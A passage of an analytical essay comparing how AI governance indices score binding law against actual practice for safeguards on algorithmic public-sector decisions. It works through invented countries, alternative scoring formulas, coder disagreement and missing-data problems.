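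Weak safeguards have never lowered a country's score much in this index. According to UCLA's *Data Critique*, a university project page, an earlier edition with three pillars used unweighted averages at every level, so one of four topics in a pillar would account for a twelfth of the final score. A country could make up for poor marks on ethics with better data or a stronger technology industry.

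The AI Governance International Evaluation Index (AGILE Index), from a team led by researchers in Beijing, scores a country's governance instruments separately from how effective its governance is. The instruments it counts include strategies and principles as well as legislation, so a country without an AI statute still earns points. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) reports that the index sorts countries into four profiles, from "all-round leaders" to "foundation seekers".

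| Index | Does binding law earn more than a guideline? | Is practice scored separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Global Index, first edition | Both count as frameworks | Yes, as government actions |
| Global Index, second edition | Counted separately, with no stated effect on the score | Implementation is recorded separately within the policy pillar |
| CAIDP | On some metrics | Partly, by asking about endorsement and implementation separately |
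| Government AI Readiness Index | Treated as alternative routes | Only the government's use of AI |
| AGILE | Legislation is one instrument among several | Yes, as effectiveness |

In all four, "practice" mostly means activity a researcher can see from outside. An agency that trained its caseworkers and opened an oversight office would count as active, even if the caseworkers then confirmed every wrong flag.

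### What the Global Index found

According to the Global Center on AI Governance, 164 of 215 recent AI-related frameworks (76 per cent) are non-binding. Non-binding frameworks are more common in poorer regions. Among cases where a framework covers one of the topics in the centre's index, 78 per cent are non-binding in the countries it groups as the Global South, compared with 42 per cent in the Global North.

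Researchers found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of cases where a framework was active. In the Global South, the figure was 45 per cent. The data cover November 2023 to September 2025, so they don't reflect the EU's later decision to postpone the high-risk duties in its AI Act.

Evidence of implementation is easier to find for some topics than for others. In Africa, researchers found it for about 66 per cent of frameworks on labour and skills, but for only 20 per cent of those on ethics and sustainability. A government can cite a training course as proof that it has carried out a skills policy, but it would find it harder to identify the wrongful decisions that an ethics policy prevented.

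The index's weakest area is the use of AI in public services, which matters most to Pell. Although 58 per cent of countries have some framework on transparency and explainability, only 18 per cent, or about 24 countries, require their governments to disclose the algorithmic systems they use. The researchers found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries.

These results could help show whether binding law makes implementation more likely, but the centre's summary doesn't split the 55 per cent into binding and non-binding frameworks. In the regional figures, the Global South has more soft law and less implementation. This fits the idea that binding law helps, but it fits equally well with the idea that richer governments can afford both lawyers and regulators.

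Norway leads the 2026 ranking with 74.66 points out of 100, followed by Italy and Ireland. The average is about 35. Since the first edition, the Netherlands has dropped from first place with 86.16 to fifth with 69.58, and the United States has dropped from 72.8 to 53.34. The pillars changed between editions, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that either country got worse.

Other indices produce a different order:

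| Index | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Global Index, 2026 | 53.34 points, outside the top 15 | 43.58 points, between 39th and 59th |
| Government AI Readiness Index, 2025 | 1st | 8th |
| Index presented at the World AI Conference in China, July 2026 | 1st | 2nd |

China's position in the first row follows from the scores of Nigeria (38th) and Thailand (60th). The last row is from China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), whose index rewards balanced development and sharing the benefits of AI as well as managing its risks. The United States leads the readiness index partly because of its companies, research institutions and computing power. South Korea was among the five leaders in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), which ranked 80 countries, but it scored only 47.69 points in the Global Index, so a government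 can probably find an index that ranks it favorably.

### Two invented countries

To see how much the formula matters, suppose two countries are scored from 0 to 1 on each safeguard, once for legal force and once for practice. Unlike in the real indices, the practice scores come from proper tests. Override is scored by the share of wrong flags that caseworkers catch, audit by the share of past decisions that an outsider can reproduce, and redress by the share of the remaining wrong decisions that get corrected.

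| | Override | Audit | Redress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, legal force | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Country A, practice | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| Country B, legal force | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Country B, practice | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.60 |

Country A has precise statutes that an independent body can enforce, but its officials mostly ignore them. Country B has little more than guidelines, but its agencies take the first two seriously.

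| Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of law and practice, weighted equally | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Square root of law times practice for each safeguard, then averaged | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| The lower of law and practice for each safeguard, then averaged | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Practice alone | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Under the plain average, a high score for law fully offsets a low score for practice, and vice versa. A country with perfect statutes that nobody follows gets 0.5, the same as a country that scores 0.5 on both.

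Which country ranks first depends on the weight given to law. A is ahead by 0.70 on law, and B is ahead by about 0.37 on practice. If law's weight is *w*, the two countries tie when 0.70 × *w* equals 0.37 × (1 − *w*), at a weight of about 0.34. If law counts for 40 per cent of the score, A wins by 0.54 to 0.48. If it counts for a third, B wins by 0.50 to 0.49. Few people could justify choosing one of these weights over the other.

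With the square-root formula, a high score on one part makes up less for a low score on the other. Country A's score for override is the square root of 1 × 0.2, or 0.45, and Country B's is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.46. Taking the square root returns the product to the original scale, so a country with 0.5 on both parts still gets 0.5. Because the formula multiplies the parts, the result is zero if either law or practice scores zero. That seems right for a law that is never practiced, but harsh on an agency whose caseworkers catch most of their errors without being ordered to.

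Under this formula, a country also gains more from improving its weaker part. If A's caseworkers caught 30 per cent of wrong flags instead of 20, its override score would rise by 0.10. If B's caseworkers caught 80 per cent instead of 70, its score would rise by only 0.03, because its law is weak.

If a ranking uses the lower of the two scores, a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on the other. B then comes out slightly ahead, because its worst scores are a little better than A's. Scoring practice alone gives law no weight of its own, so a statute counts only if it changes how officials behave.

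In the 2026 Global Index, a high score in one pillar seems to have offset Thailand's low scores in the other two. According to PostToday (2026), a Thai news site, the country scored 29.57 for AI policy and 19.55 for civil society engagement, but 36.99 overall. If the overall score is an average of the three pillars, the third must be much higher, about 62 if the pillars are weighted equally. PostToday says Thailand's strengths are its workforce and infrastructure, neither of which gives anyone a right of appeal.

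### Whether the weakest safeguard should cap the score

The formulas so far let a good override score make up for poor redress. An index could instead limit a country's score to that of its weakest safeguard. With law and practice weighted equally, A would drop only from 0.62 to 0.60, while B, whose weakest safeguard is redress, would drop from 0.45 to 0.30. On practice alone, B would still lead, but only by 0.30 to 0.20.

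One reason for a cap is that the safeguards depend on each other. A cap also stops a government from gaining points easily, for example by filling an algorithm register while leaving appeals unchanged.

Override and redress can partly replace each other, since override catches a mistake before it does harm and redress corrects it afterwards. Suppose two countries each wrongly flag 100 people. In Country A, caseworkers catch 20 of these mistakes and redress later corrects 16 of the other 80, so 64 people never get their money. In Country B, caseworkers catch 70 and redress corrects nine of the other 30, so 21 people never get theirs.

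Suppose caseworkers in a third country catch 90 of 100 mistakes and redress corrects only two of the remaining ten, so eight people lose their money for good. A strict cap on the practice score would give that country 0.2, the same as country A, where 64 people lose their money. This is a serious objection to a cap if the aim is to measure how many people the safeguards protect. It is less serious if the aim is to find out whether everyone has a remedy, because those eight people have almost no way to get their money back.

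Auditability isn't part of that calculation, but nobody could have worked out the other two numbers without it. A low audit score is therefore a reason to trust a country's other scores less. An index could show this with a wider margin of error, which would be more informative than lowering the total.

### The case for weighting law heavily

If her caseworker misses the mistake, Pell can ask a court to enforce the safeguards in Country A, but not in Country B. If the court strikes down the whole method, as a Dutch court did with SyRI, thousands of others benefit too.

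Law also tends to outlast the people who made it. A new minister can drop a guideline quickly, whereas changing a statute usually takes a public vote. Statutes can still be delayed or weakened. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI before they applied, and the UK replaced its version of Article 22 of the GDPR with a weaker rule. Both had to make these changes openly, and opponents had time to object.

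A rough calculation shows how much this durability matters. Suppose a new government in Country B drops the guidelines and average practice there falls from 0.60 to 0.10, while Country A stays at 0.23. Over ten years, B still protects people better on average if its guidelines lasted more than about 2.6 years. On these numbers, durability alone doesn't justify ranking A first.

The argument is stronger if law changes practice over time. If lawsuits and inspections raise A's practice score by 0.05 every year, its average over the decade is about 0.46, and B's guidelines would have to last more than seven years to match it. The proper weight for law therefore depends on how long voluntary norms survive and how quickly enforceable ones start to work. None of the four indices estimates either. Article 22 suggests that enforceable norms can be slow to work, since it took effect in 2018 and the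 large fine against Uber came in 2026.

Favouring law is also practical because researchers can read it, whereas hardly any government has published how often its caseworkers detect errors. An index that gave most of its weight to practice today would have to reward budgets, consultations and new offices, which a government can produce without helping anyone like Pell.

### The case for weighting practice heavily

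Country A ranks first even though 43 more people lose their money there. An index that gives full credit for law can rank a country highly while most of its safeguards are symbolic.

Unused laws are common enough to matter in these rankings. The Open Government Partnership, an alliance of governments and civil society groups, compared what countries' laws require with what they publish on subjects such as public contracts and political donations. *Broken Links*, its report, found that in nearly all policy areas, far more countries require data to be collected than publish any. Disclosure about algorithms may follow the same pattern. Few employers published audits under New York City's law on hiring algorithms, while the voluntary Dutch algorithm register has kept growing.

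A ranking that scores both law and practice may also count the same improvement twice. If a statute makes caseworkers more careful, the practice score already includes that improvement, and if it doesn't, there is no obvious reason to reward the country for having the statute.

Governments also respond to rankings. The cheapest way to climb an index that favours law is to pass an act and give the regulator no staff. A government can also cheat on an index that favours practice, for example by planting errors that are easy to find, but it at least has to run a test.

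Nigeria, which ranked first in Africa in the 2026 Global Index, shows how hard it is to know what a law is worth. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* (2026), the index's report counts the country's 2023 data protection act among its major strengths, partly because the act prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing. This prohibition is similar to Europe's Article 22 and is better than no rule. Knowing how far it protects a Nigerian claimant would require finding out whether anyone has used it against a public agency, and whether an agency can avoid it by having a caseworker click to approve the automated decision.

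As a compromise, a researcher could score the obligation and precision of a duty from the text of the law, but withhold the third part of the credit for legal force, for enforcement, until a court or independent regulator has acted against a public body. If nobody had ever enforced Country A's statutes, its legal force would drop from 1 to 0.67. With law and practice weighted equally, A would then score 0.45, the same as B. The drawback is that a new law would start with a low score, and an old law would also score low if agencies obeyed it so well that nobody needed to go to court.

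An index can also avoid the choice by publishing the parts separately, as the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA does for democracy. *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology, Version 10* (2026) covers 174 countries with 155 indicators and reports several attributes of democracy, but gives no overall score. For the invented countries, that would mean printing "law 1.0, practice 0.23" beside "law 0.3, practice 0.60". A minister in Country A would see at once that the country does not need another statute. Newspapers would probably still average the two numbers, but the index's publishers would not have endorsed the average.

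### When two coders disagree

Someone has to decide that a guideline has a legal force of 0.3. A second coder might give Country B's guidelines 0.4, perhaps because a central office can demand an explanation from agencies that ignore them. The square-root formula would then put both countries at 0.48, erasing Country A's lead even though nothing had changed in either country.

Coders can disagree in this way about real laws. Article 22 is binding in both Germany and the Netherlands, but Dutch regulators can fine a public agency and German ones can't. One coder might give both countries full marks because the text is the same. Another might mark Germany down for the lack of fines, and a third might mark both down because the article may not apply when a caseworker presses "confirm".

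The first edition of the Global Index had 138 researchers, each of whom answered 1,862 questions about one country. Reviewers then checked all the answers. For the second edition, the Global Center on AI Governance chose its researchers from more than 1,000 applicants and trained them on the indicators, according to its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). Local researchers can read laws in the original language and know where to look for evidence. But if each country has its own researcher, two countries' scores may differ partly because one researcher was stricter than the other.

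Two people can measure this by scoring the same country independently. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which rates AI producers rather than countries, includes this kind of check. The results need careful reading because coders often agree by chance. Suppose two coders each classify 76 per cent of frameworks as non-binding, as in the Global Index. Even if they assigned the labels at random in that proportion, they would agree 64 per cent of the time. If they actually agree on 85 per cent, their agreement is only about three-fifths of the way from chance to perfect.

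A language model can apply the same instructions to every country, but it may also repeat the same mistake in all of them. *Technical Methodology* (2026), from the environmental research group Global Footprint Network, describes how the group uses a model to score policy documents. The model must extract the evidence and justify a score in writing before giving the number. To keep the model from missing a single penalty clause in a long law, the group splits documents of more than 10,000 words into sections, has the model read each one independently, and then merges the results.

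This should help the model find the clause, but legal force often depends on two passages far apart. Article 22 prohibits automated decisions but allows them if a national law authorises them, and that law is in a different document. A model that reads the prohibition and the exemption separately might score each correctly and still give the country the wrong score. A lawyer who knows the country could check a sample of the results.

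### When nobody knows

Kumar and colleagues report that the first edition of the Global Index replaced missing values with either zeros or the regional average. A zero treats a country as if it did nothing, when it may only have failed to publish, while a regional average gives a secretive government credit for its neighbours' work. If Pell's agency reported that its caseworkers catch 19 per cent of wrong flags, it could score lower than an agency that reported nothing and received the average.

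Kumar and colleagues also warn that using public data could bias the results towards transparent governments rather than effective ones. The AGILE Index has the same problem. The World Economic Forum reports that countries that publish data on how they govern AI score "markedly higher" on the maturity of their institutions, and takes this as a sign that transparency drives progress. That may be so, but researchers can only give points for what they find, so countries that publish more would score higher even if their institutions were no better.

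Iida and colleagues believe their readiness index understates China's abilities because outsiders can see so little of what the government does. China's ranking was also unstable. In December, Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*, reported that China was sixth, but the report that replaced the original version the following January puts it eighth.

Evidence of harm has a similar bias. The Dutch benefits scandal became known because journalists and members of parliament were free to pursue it. A country without a free press might have done worse and still not be among the 35 countries where researchers found credible evidence of misuse.

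*Measuring What Matters* handles missing evidence by reporting two scores, one that counts unknowns as zero and one that leaves them out, along with how much of the evidence was available. Suppose that nobody had measured redress in Country B. Its practice score would be 0.50 on the first method and 0.75 on the second, with two of three safeguards covered. The true figure of 0.60 lies between them. The second score is too high because the missing safeguard is the weakest of the three. This may be typical, since a government has the least reason to measure what it does badly.

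### Bad laws that are well enforced

A law can be binding, precise and followed, and still cause a safeguard to fail. In Australian aged care, the rules do not let assessors replace the algorithm's result, and assessors comply. A coder who asked only whether the country has a binding rule on human intervention and whether officials follow it would give the system full marks for override, but one who asked whether the law lets a person correct a wrong result would give it zero. If three safeguards counted equally, the wording of that question alone would change the total by a third of the scale.

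The coefficient in the first edition of the Global Index can make this problem worse, because it rests on the assumption that good government makes every framework more valuable. But an efficient state also carries out harmful rules more thoroughly. In Arkansas, for instance, hearing officers faithfully obeyed a rule against questioning the algorithm's method.

Some laws about automation simply permit it, including Australian statutes that authorise automated decisions without any safeguards. A researcher who only counted laws could mistake these for strict regulation, so coders need to read what each law requires before they score how firmly it binds.

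Deciding how low to score a bad law is harder. A zero gives Australia's aged-care rules the same score as a country with no rule at all, where an assessor might at least use her own judgment. That is an argument for scores below zero. But people disagree about which laws are bad. The Arkansas algorithm, for example, cut many people's hours of care but increased others'.

An index therefore needs a standard for what a good law should contain. The Global Index derives its indicators from UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and the OECD AI Principles, both of which are voluntary.
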